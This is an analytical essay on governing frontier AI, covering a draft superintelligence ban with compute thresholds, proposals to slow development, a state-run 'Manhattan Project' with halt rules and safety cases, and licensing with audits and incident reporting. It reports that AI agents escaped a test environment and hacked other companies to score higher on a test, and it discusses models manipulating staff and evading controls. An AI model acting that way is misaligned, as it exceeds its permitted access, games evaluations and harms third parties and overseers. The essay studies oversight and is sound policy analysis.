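| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, in further training of a finished model | Forbidden |

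The upper limit is a thousandth of the one in Forethought's draft treaty, and the most advanced models had already exceeded it by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Companies could keep running those models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

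Anyone with computing power greater than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a facility open to inspection. Owners could keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they were. Members would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster. The following times assume that the chips do low-precision arithmetic at half their maximum speed:

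| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | When authorities expect to have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last row conflicts with the 120-day deadline, so the drafters do not seem to expect members to meet it for the smallest clusters. The first row shows how quickly a member with a large data centre could break the agreement, although a superintelligence would presumably need far more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and dismantling the factories that make them. A state that wanted to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because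 they were optimistic about inspection.

Limits on computing would not work for long by themselves, because better algorithms have cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10<sup>27</sup> calculations today would take 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about ordinary home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, publish or teach any research that the agreement's technical body banned, but scientists could still develop AI for particular jobs such as diagnosing disease. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But if the limits would be ineffective without the research ban,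 a government cannot sensibly adopt the chip controls and leave the ban out.

### Who would run it, and how it could end

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. A technical body would manage the registers, inspections and list of permitted methods, and its director could change the limits for thirty days in an emergency. Both governments would also collect their own intelligence and receive everything the technical body learned.

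The council could act only by consensus, even to order a surprise inspection or find that a member had broken the rules. Under the draft as written, the United States or China could block a case against itself, much as a great power's veto threatened to do in the 1946 negotiations. However, a member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could act alone, and the council would review its action afterwards. In a dispute between the two leading powers, enforcement would therefore rest on the threat that one would sabotage or bomb the other's data centres.

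Countries that stayed out would face the same threat without having agreed to it. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. If an outside country still tried to build superintelligence, members would first use trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or carry out military strikes. The draft forbids annexing territory and requires an attacker to state publicly what would make it stop. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but the country under attack would not have agreed to this.

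Scher and colleagues suggest a gradual, hypothetical route to a full agreement. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. They would then disclose their most important systems to each other every year and give notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and only then would the full agreement take effect. Neither side would have to trust the other with much at the start. However, the pressure that could make a ban acceptable might come too late for the earlier steps.

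The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave after a year's notice but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it could be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions: years of success in solving AI control problems, agreement among experts on the methods, strong safeguards against misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. A ban could therefore be the first stage of something like the shared project in the previous section.

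### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that both companies endorsed the letter.

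The signatories asked the American government to back work with other countries on the technical and governance tools that a deliberate AI slowdown would require. They wrote that the world does not yet have such tools, in language that Fortune (2026) describes as careful and slightly vague. They did not ask any government to slow AI down, and a government could grant the whole request without delaying any AI system. The request might still matter, because in some versions of the earlier race model both developers would slow down if each could check on the other.

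In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he expected progress to "still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his two reasons: companies increasingly use AI to build its successors, and an incident involving OpenAI's agents had shown what a system could do beyond its assigned task. He forecast that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

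His plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wants governments to support forms of coordination between companies that are legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. He also wants them to pass regulation, negotiate abroad, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that China does not take the lead because of a slowdown. He does not ask governments to ban any kind of AI.

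The conditions on China make his third step harder. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would have little reason to join an agreement meant partly to keep it behind. The draft treaty deals with this better because it gives China an equal veto and requires the United States to give up its lead.

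Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, also endorsed the essay. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model would protect people from its misuse but would not address Amodei's first concern, because AI that speeds up research does so inside the company.

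Amodei and the supporters of a ban disagree mainly about how far care can reduce the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, because it depends on how people build AI. That is surely partly right, but it doesn't show that any developer can make the chance acceptably small for a superintelligence. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his position more than he argues for it, and considers even the best current practice badly inadequate.

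They also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent studying current models could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might not be enough and want to prepare for it to take decades. Neither side has strong evidence, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

### Who decides that safety has been shown

Someone has to judge whether safety has been shown. The public statement gives this role to scientists and the public, but doesn't explain how to measure a consensus or what would happen if a tenth of the experts disagreed. Under the draft agreement, the American and Chinese governments would decide. They could change the agreement whenever both consented, while other members could only make recommendations, even though they had put their own chips under inspection. Either government could also keep the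 ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety, such as expecting to lose the race that would follow.

The proposals for a slowdown do not fully solve this problem either. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This commercial interest is a good reason not to let Amodei's company set the pace, though it does not refute his argument.

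Critics could also say the standard is impossible to meet, because nobody can show a system is safe without building it. Supporters can reply that researchers could still study existing models, and that the monitored project at the end of the ban would allow small, cautious steps. This answers part of the objection, but success with weaker systems would still be indirect evidence about stronger ones. The judges would therefore eventually have to accept some risk, and neither the statement nor the draft specifies how much.

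### What a ban would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Under a ban, people could still use today's models and develop new medical tools, but discoveries that require more capable general systems would be delayed.

The longer a delay lasts, the more it must lower the risk of extinction to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion alive. As a rough calculation, suppose that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths on arrival, which is more than even Amodei claims. A one-year delay would then save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A thirty-year ban would have to lower it by more than 22.5 points, which is more than twice the entire 10% risk that Scher and colleagues use.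 If AI would prevent only a third of deaths, the threshold for thirty years would fall to 7.5 points.

The calculation includes only people alive today, and anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a much longer delay. It also assumes that delay reduces the risk, which is more plausible if researchers use the time well. Still, a slowdown of a year or two is much easier to justify than a ban lasting decades. The case for such a ban depends heavily on how likely disaster is and how much weight future people are given.

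Some critics of a long pause expect AI to help solve the problem of controlling AI, so they think stopping too early would give up the best tool for the job. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be good enough at this work and better ones may not be safe to rely on, though both positions concern systems that do not yet exist.

### Whether governments would gain too much power

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that governments already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. The ban would apply to states as well as companies, so no government would be allowed to build superintelligence for itself, as it would under a national project.

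The comparison with chemical weapons is reasonable for most people, who would hardly notice the rules, but less convincing for AI researchers. The draft would allow American and Chinese officials to interview them, and the technical body could track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. An American law of 1946 set a legal precedent by making information about nuclear weapons secret by default, but its conflict with free speech remains unresolved. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing the principles of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

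Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the powers they propose, but they think the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That number is a guess, though the worry about concentrated power is plausible. Their own proposal must also meet the burden of proof, since surveillance powers can be hard to take back. Narrow legal limits and oversight by several countries would help, and people could repeal a law but not undo extinction.

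### Work outside the ban

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates come from comparing models and could change quickly, but they support the view that a ban would have to be worldwide.

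The concentration of the chip industry is also evidence that members could keep large projects from moving abroad. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Small projects are harder to stop. A few researchers with ordinary computers could look for a method that needs much less computing, and the draft acknowledges that its agreement would not survive if they found one. As precedents for using force, the draft cites the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These show that strong states will attack a weaker one's nuclear programme, but not that anyone would attack a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons, or that the attack would be safer than the project.

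Delay also makes enforcement harder by giving models time to become capable of helping to build superintelligence. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not contribute much to that work, so inspectors could concentrate on training and largely ignore how people used finished models. A year later, Amodei warned that AI had begun to help build its successors. If he is right, a ban adopted now would also have to control what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues expected to be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

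## A national project run by the state

Supporters of a national project doubt that a worldwide ban would hold. They want a state to do the work itself, in guarded laboratories and under rules it can enforce on its own staff.

The best argument made by supporters of a national project is that a state can better protect AI models from theft. An AI company has to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing its model's weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND research that found this may be impossible without government help. A state can vet staff, guard buildings, catch spies and prosecute people who leak.

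A state can also put one authority in charge. Companies tend to relax their safety rules when a rival gets ahead. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping work, and voters would know which government to blame if work continued past it.

A national project with a year's lead could spend several months testing a system before anyone else could build one. A company with four rivals close behind has much less time for testing.

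The main precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb. It supports some of these claims much better than others.

### The Manhattan Project as an organisation

Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, but for three years the American atomic programme had little money and poor leadership. As Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed away a secret British report on how to make a bomb. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied.

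In September 1942 the project got top priority and a new head, General Leslie Groves. He answered to a small military policy committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush. Above the committee were the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and President Roosevelt. Decisions came quickly because so few people stood between Groves and Roosevelt. Oppenheimer ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos under Groves, and industrial companies built and operated the factories under contract. The project pursued two different bomb designs and several ways of making the material for them. American aircraft dropped one bomb of each design, three days apart, in August 1945.

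Ord puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Spending peaked in 1944 at 0.4% of national output, and the whole programme cost about as much as nine days of the war. It employed about 125,000 people in June 1944, but around 500,000 worked on it at some point, because conditions were bad and many workers left. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which mainly enriched uranium, took 60% of the money, while scientific research took only 8%. The state's main contribution was therefore to build enormous factories for a product that no company could have sold. Companies already pay for the largest AI systems, so the need for state funding is a weaker reason for a national project in AI.

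Groves let people learn only what their own job required, so most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. This limited what any one spy could steal, but it was also dangerous. Visiting physicists from Los Alamos found staff there storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told the staff about the risk. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer let scientists discuss one another's work freely, which helped them solve hard problems but also gave the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs more to pass on.

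Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because politicians spent little time on the subject and scientists had some of the best ideas. The physicist Niels Bohr, for instance, wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, to try to prevent an arms race. He persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea. Soviet spies already had access to the secret, so there was little to lose by trying, although nobody knows whether it would have worked. Ord suggests that the government should have asked the scientists for written advice while making clear that it was free to ignore what they wrote.

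### What Congress and Truman knew

Congress paid for the project, but very few of its members knew what it was. At first, officials hid the money in other parts of the army's budget. In 1944 they told a handful of leaders in each house about the project, and those leaders got the funding approved without debate.

Harry Truman nearly discovered the atomic bomb project in 1943, when he was a senator investigating waste in war contracts and asked about a huge plant in Washington State. He dropped the matter when Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to. Truman became Vice President in January 1945, but Roosevelt never properly briefed him on the bomb. Stimson mentioned an immensely powerful new explosive to him on the evening of Roosevelt's death. On 25 April, about fifteen weeks before Hiroshima, Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave him a full account. By then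 the Soviet government had known for about three years that the Americans were working on a bomb.

The secrecy thus kept out elected politicians more effectively than it kept out a foreign power. This weakens the claim that a national project would be accountable. The project answered to the President, but almost nobody who could have questioned him knew enough to do so. A peacetime project could be more accountable, because congressional committees have overseen secret intelligence programmes since the 1970s.

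Even the prospect of being held to account later can lead officials to make bad decisions. The physicist Leo Szilard reported that James Byrnes had told him Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent on the atomic bomb. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop the bomb, and says it may have played a role in the decision.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

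In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer and a group of physicists were discussing a possible hydrogen bomb when one of them, Edward Teller, realized that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a reaction in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans, which might then spread around the world. Oppenheimer informed his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humankind. The physicists immediately did further calculations and found that the danger appeared only because Teller had used very pessimistic assumptions. Teller agreed that such a reaction was impossible. He and two colleagues wrote up a full analysis in 1946, a year after the first test.

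The project deserves some credit because the worry reached a senior official quickly, and able people studied it and got the right answer. But nobody outside the project checked their work, and those who studied it all wanted their country to have the bomb. Ord also questions whether a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everybody that the checking was good enough.

Ord compares the 1942 group's calculation with the one for the Castle Bravo test in 1954. Los Alamos scientists, with more time and knowledge than the 1942 group, badly underestimated that explosion because they assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to it. The comparison is imperfect, since predicting the exact size of an explosion is harder than showing that a reaction falls far short of sustaining itself. Still, Castle Bravo shows that a team of experts can share a false assumption.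 Ord proposes that one team should have made the strongest case against going ahead, and that another should have analysed the problem independently. Both would have needed few resources. An AI project would need such teams even more, because it has no well-tested physics that could rule out a disaster by calculation.

### Work after Germany had dropped out

Many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Ord thinks the fear was reasonable, since Germany had started early and later spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the project. But in 1942 German officials gave their bomb program a lower priority. The Americans and British did surprisingly little spying on it, so they kept racing a rival that had largely given up. Fear that Germany would poison Allied food with radioactive material also led some leading American scientists to begin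 theoretical work on the same weapon in 1943.

In late 1944 American investigators following the troops across Europe found papers showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at about that time, and he seems to have been the only scientist who resigned because there was no German bomb to counter. By then officials saw other uses for the weapon. It might make an invasion of Japan unnecessary, end the war before the Soviet Union joined it in Asia, and strengthen the American position in Europe.

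In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others on the project signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender on known terms. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and Truman never saw it. According to Ord, it mainly encouraged Groves to act against Szilard and fire many of the signers.

The project was very effective at completing its work, but no official was responsible for asking whether it should continue once the original reason for it had gone. A cautious AI project would have to be able to stop, so it would need a rule for stopping from the beginning.

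### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, but set no conditions for stopping. It asked Congress to give the executive branch long-term contracting powers and money for leading AI and data centre companies, and to give AI top priority in defence procurement. The companies would therefore have done most of the work, so the plan was less like Los Alamos than its name suggested.

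Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful argument that June. He feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might rule forever, and he took the risk of losing control of AI seriously. He thought a large American lead was the answer to both, because the United States could use up part of it on safety work at the most dangerous moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

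Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. Aschenbrenner assumed that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory. He also assumed that China would later accept American terms, or that the United States could disarm it with bearable losses. An American monopoly could also lead to a dictatorship in the United States, and a government with a lead might not use it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about controlling superintelligence.

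A national project may also have only a short lead over its rivals. Soviet spies collected perhaps 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, and historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Ord finds that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. He expects that ideas from an AI project with security as good as that of Los Alamos would leak about as fast, leaving almost no time for safety work at the end. He concludes that researchers must work on safety and capability at the same time.

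A thief who took a finished model could catch up even faster, without having to build factories as the Soviet Union did. The United States' lead also seems too short. Scher and colleagues estimated it at six months in 2025, and Amodei wants an extra year or two, so the country would have had to make its lead two to four times as long and then prevent theft. Pooling the companies' chips and researchers might lengthen the lead, but nobody knows by how much.

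### A project designed to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but asks how to make such a project safer if it does. Her answer differs sharply from the Commission's. She says the project should keep measuring how hard advanced AI is to control, and be ready to abandon rapid AGI development if the results are discouraging.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by telling a designated colleague, who could stop it without anyone else's permission. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had become good at manipulating people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production.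 The President could also order a halt.

To restart or go further, staff would need a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its next use. They would present one before training, after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to new systems or data. Each time, a supermajority of a board would have to approve the next step.

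The board would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, and Congress would grant it legal powers. In 1945 a committee advised Truman on the use of the bomb, but the four physicists who assisted it were not full members and could only make recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants as one model for appointments. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Her proposed board could issue binding decisions, which the existing board cannot do.

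Several other parts of the design would address failures of the Manhattan Project. Staff could dissent anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to try to resolve the disagreement. Auditors would look for weaknesses in the safety methods, while a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each new stage. The people tracking China's progress would be independent of the people building AGI, who might otherwise exaggerate the threat to get more money or move faster. The board would limit how much the project could use AI to accelerate its own research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it.

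The most unusual feature is the option of switching to an international delay. From the start, a separate group at a national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. If the board judged that work could not safely continue for some time, the United States would tell China that it had paused, show it evidence of the dangerous capability if possible, and propose a treaty. The project could then use its lead to negotiate a delay instead of trying to win. But Chinese officials might suspect a trick, and the evidence that would convince them could also help them build the same system.

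Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects that a project following her rules would have to pause, perhaps for a long time. That makes the design safer, but harder to reconcile with most politicians' reason for funding it, which is to win a race. A President who had promised to win would have to choose board members willing to lose, and leave them in office when they voted to stop.

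### Bringing in allies and companies

Belfield thinks an American-led partnership with allies and companies could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project run by one state or one large company. It could also be less threatening to other countries and harder to misuse. Partners would join partly for access to scarce AI chips, and the largest training runs would take place at a few heavily guarded sites.

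The Manhattan Project offers evidence both for and against including allies. Ord thinks the United States probably could not have built a bomb during the war without Britain, whose scientists had worked out important parts of the theory and pressed the Americans to take it seriously. But Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, reached Los Alamos as a member of the British mission. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to share information and not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent. Congress, which had not been told of this agreement, passed a law in 1946 that ended most of the sharing. An ally that gave up its own AI programme in return for a secret promise could likewise be cut off. It would be safer with a treaty that Congress had approved and with some of the chips on its own territory.

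### One project or several

If the American government merged the country's leading AI companies instead of leaving them separate under strict rules, none of them would have to cut corners to beat the others. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might do this without formal nationalisation, by using emergency procurement powers to take up the necessary computing capacity, though the legality is disputed.

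But a merger would not remove foreign rivals, and it might make them more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, replacing five half-hostile teams with two fully hostile ones lowers the chance of disaster only from 60% to 50% if nobody knows any team's capability. If everyone knows every team's capability, the change does not lower the chance at all.

The security argument for a single state project is also uncertain. Guarding one project is easier than guarding five, and the state would take the job more seriously if the project were its own. But a thief who got into the single project would find the best ideas of all the companies in one place, so foreign governments would have more reason to try to steal them. A government could also protect several companies without merging them, by vetting their staff and helping to guard their data centres.

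The strongest reason to keep several companies is to avoid concentrating power. When companies compete, customers can leave a bad one, researchers can move to another, and outsiders can compare their claims about their models. If one company tried to use its AI to seize power, the others and the government would have their own systems to resist with. A single state project would remove most of these checks and put the best AI under the same command as the army. Hastings-Woodhouse includes an attempted coup from inside the project among the emergencies it should plan for, but her study does not cover the wider problem of concentrated power. Her board could judge only whether a system was technically safe, so it could not stop a President from using a safe one against political opponents.

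In 2024, Forethought compared having one Western AGI project with having several, and tentatively concluded that they should not be merged. It thought a merger posed a fairly clear danger of concentrating power, but that it was unclear whether merging would improve security or reduce racing. That judgement seems right for a merger under one government. It would be less convincing if the companies were already so close in the race that none dared to pause, and a binding law could not make them.

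### The case against racing China

The argument for a national project depends heavily on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, partly because they do not see the secrecy and strict technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They also think American companies have promoted the idea of a race partly out of self-interest. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed the sale of some powerful chips to China.

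A secret Chinese project could exist, but American officials have made serious mistakes before by overestimating how fast a real enemy was moving. In the 1940s they thought Germany was closer to an atomic bomb than it was, and in the late 1950s they feared a Soviet lead in long-range missiles when there was none.

Starting a national project could also create the race that its supporters fear. Ord thinks Germany would very probably have expanded its bomb programme in 1942 if it had known how much the Americans were doing. Keeping an AI project secret for long would be difficult. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that well-known physicists had stopped publishing and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. A modern project would also need large data centres, which could give it away. The Commission also recommended a race in a public report.

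Rendall and colleagues think a race could lead to war in several ways. Each side might give AI more control over its weapons, including nuclear ones, to save time in a crisis. Neither could count the other's AI capabilities as easily as its missiles, so both might expect to win. A government might also attack because it thought its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, perhaps by finding all the government's nuclear submarines or building a perfect missile defence. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries already risk a conflict.

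There are good reasons to doubt that a preventive war is likely. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that simple countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues accept some of this but point out that fear alone can make governments quick to attack. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over a smaller shift in power than superintelligence might bring.

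They consider loss of control the newest and perhaps the gravest danger. A race would leave less time for research on controlling AI, keep the public from learning about the risks, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Officials who believed that losing the race would be as bad as extinction might accept a very high risk of extinction to avoid losing.

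Supporters of a national project can reply that the United States cannot make China hold back by holding back itself. This is true, and it would be a strong reason to act if there were good evidence that China was racing. Before deciding whether to merge the companies, the government could look for that evidence, improve the companies' security and develop ways to verify compliance with an agreement. These steps would be useful whatever China was doing, and would provoke it much less than announcing a race to AGI.

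## Private development under licence and audit

A government can control its AI companies without merging them. It can leave the work, the cost and most of the profit to private owners, forbid them to train or release dangerous systems without permission, and send auditors to check that they obey. Governments already regulate privately built aircraft and privately developed medicines this way.

Supporters of this view want to divide power over the technology. A company that wanted to release a dangerous system would need the consent of officials who would not profit from the release. A president who wanted to use AI against political opponents would need the help of competing companies with their own shareholders, lawyers and staff. Licensing could also slow the race between domestic developers. The two developers in the earlier example both do better when neither hurries, so both should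 welcome a regulator who requires them to be careful. But the regulator has no power over a developer abroad.

### What would need a licence

Lawmakers first have to decide which activity to license. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a long dispute over whether rules should apply to AI models or to their uses. Supporters of rules for uses want developers to be free to experiment. Supporters of rules for models want to put the burden on a few developers and leave everyone else free to use AI. Rules on use come too late for the worst risks, because someone could steal a model, or it could escape during training, without anyone having applied for permission to use it.

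Belfield would therefore start with training. He favours a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a hundred times the limit in the draft ban and a tenth of the one in Forethought's treaty. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but developers know in advance how much they will use. At first, companies would only have to notify the government of a large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need approval. Auditors could look for secret runs by sending coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with a secret run. Companies that refused to cooperate would not get enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

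The threshold is hard to keep at the right level because, as with the draft ban's limits, better algorithms would let developers build equally capable systems that fall below it. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only the few largest developers, but raising it would exempt even more of these systems. A licence for the whole company would avoid part of this problem, because it could also cover what the company does with models it never releases.

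### The safety case

To get a licence, a company would submit a safety case. Belfield's version would cover the system's expected abilities and risks, the company's security, and its plans for testing. A developer might argue that a model is too weak to help anyone make a pathogen, and support this with tests in which skilled people tried to get such help. Once a model is strong enough to help, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent people from getting that help. This is harder to prove because an attacker may try something the testers didn't think of.

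The company also chooses the evidence, so the regulator needs staff who can notice what is missing. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The American nuclear regulator did this in 1986 by setting a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying suddenly in an accident. It also uses a target of at most one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, which would mean about one per century across the roughly 94 reactors now running. Engineers can estimate such figures from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data for AI systems that are trying to get around their controls.

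*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories sort AI models into hazard levels, each with required safeguards, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. This would stop companies from writing their own standards. The agencies would still need to know what a model can do before assigning it a level.

### Evaluators inside the company

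A safety case may be out of date within weeks, so many proposals would also place evaluators inside the company. The Pentagon already stations inspectors in its contractors' factories. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would put outside evaluators in AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

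OpenAI's first arrangements were far from the highest level. In November 2026 it announced that four research groups would assess its internal models. Its chief executive had promised "employee-like access". But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI could withhold information from one group, Apollo Research, and choose which employees Apollo spoke to. Another, Transluce, could see only models and documents that OpenAI had approved. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these details come largely from the announcements.

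Effective audits would need more evaluators as well as better access. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, three outside researchers had six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' work was often wrong or overconfident.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for future work. An employee of METR, another of OpenAI's four assessors, told a California Senate hearing that auditors felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for their ratings. An expert panel convened by California's governor therefore recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to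 Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). This would remove much of the pressure, but the field is so small that the state may struggle to find auditors without ties to the industry. Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce all contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

There is also a dispute over what evaluators may publish. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests a sensible division in which the company may correct errors and point out dangerous details, an independent reviewer decides what to remove, and the evaluator keeps control of the conclusions. But publishing a conclusion doesn't force anyone to act on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, warns that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools.

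### Reporting incidents

Regulators can learn from small failures only if they hear about them. The California panel wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state to protect contractors and former employees who report risks. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting duties as an early step because governments would learn about frontier AI from the reports, and the duties wouldn't slow innovation much.

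A duty to report incidents can fail if the law defines "incident" too narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how an incident at a frontier developer could fall outside the European duty because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents. Companies also have a reason to read any definition narrowly, since a report can be evidence in a lawsuit. American aviation regulators reduce this problem by giving pilots some protection from penalties when they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

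### Liability and insurance

Making companies pay for the harm they cause would give them a reason to be careful even where no regulator is looking. The Institute for Law & AI recommends strict liability for some AI harms, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness. It also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses. An insurer that might have to pay claims has good reason to inspect a company and charge more for bad practice.

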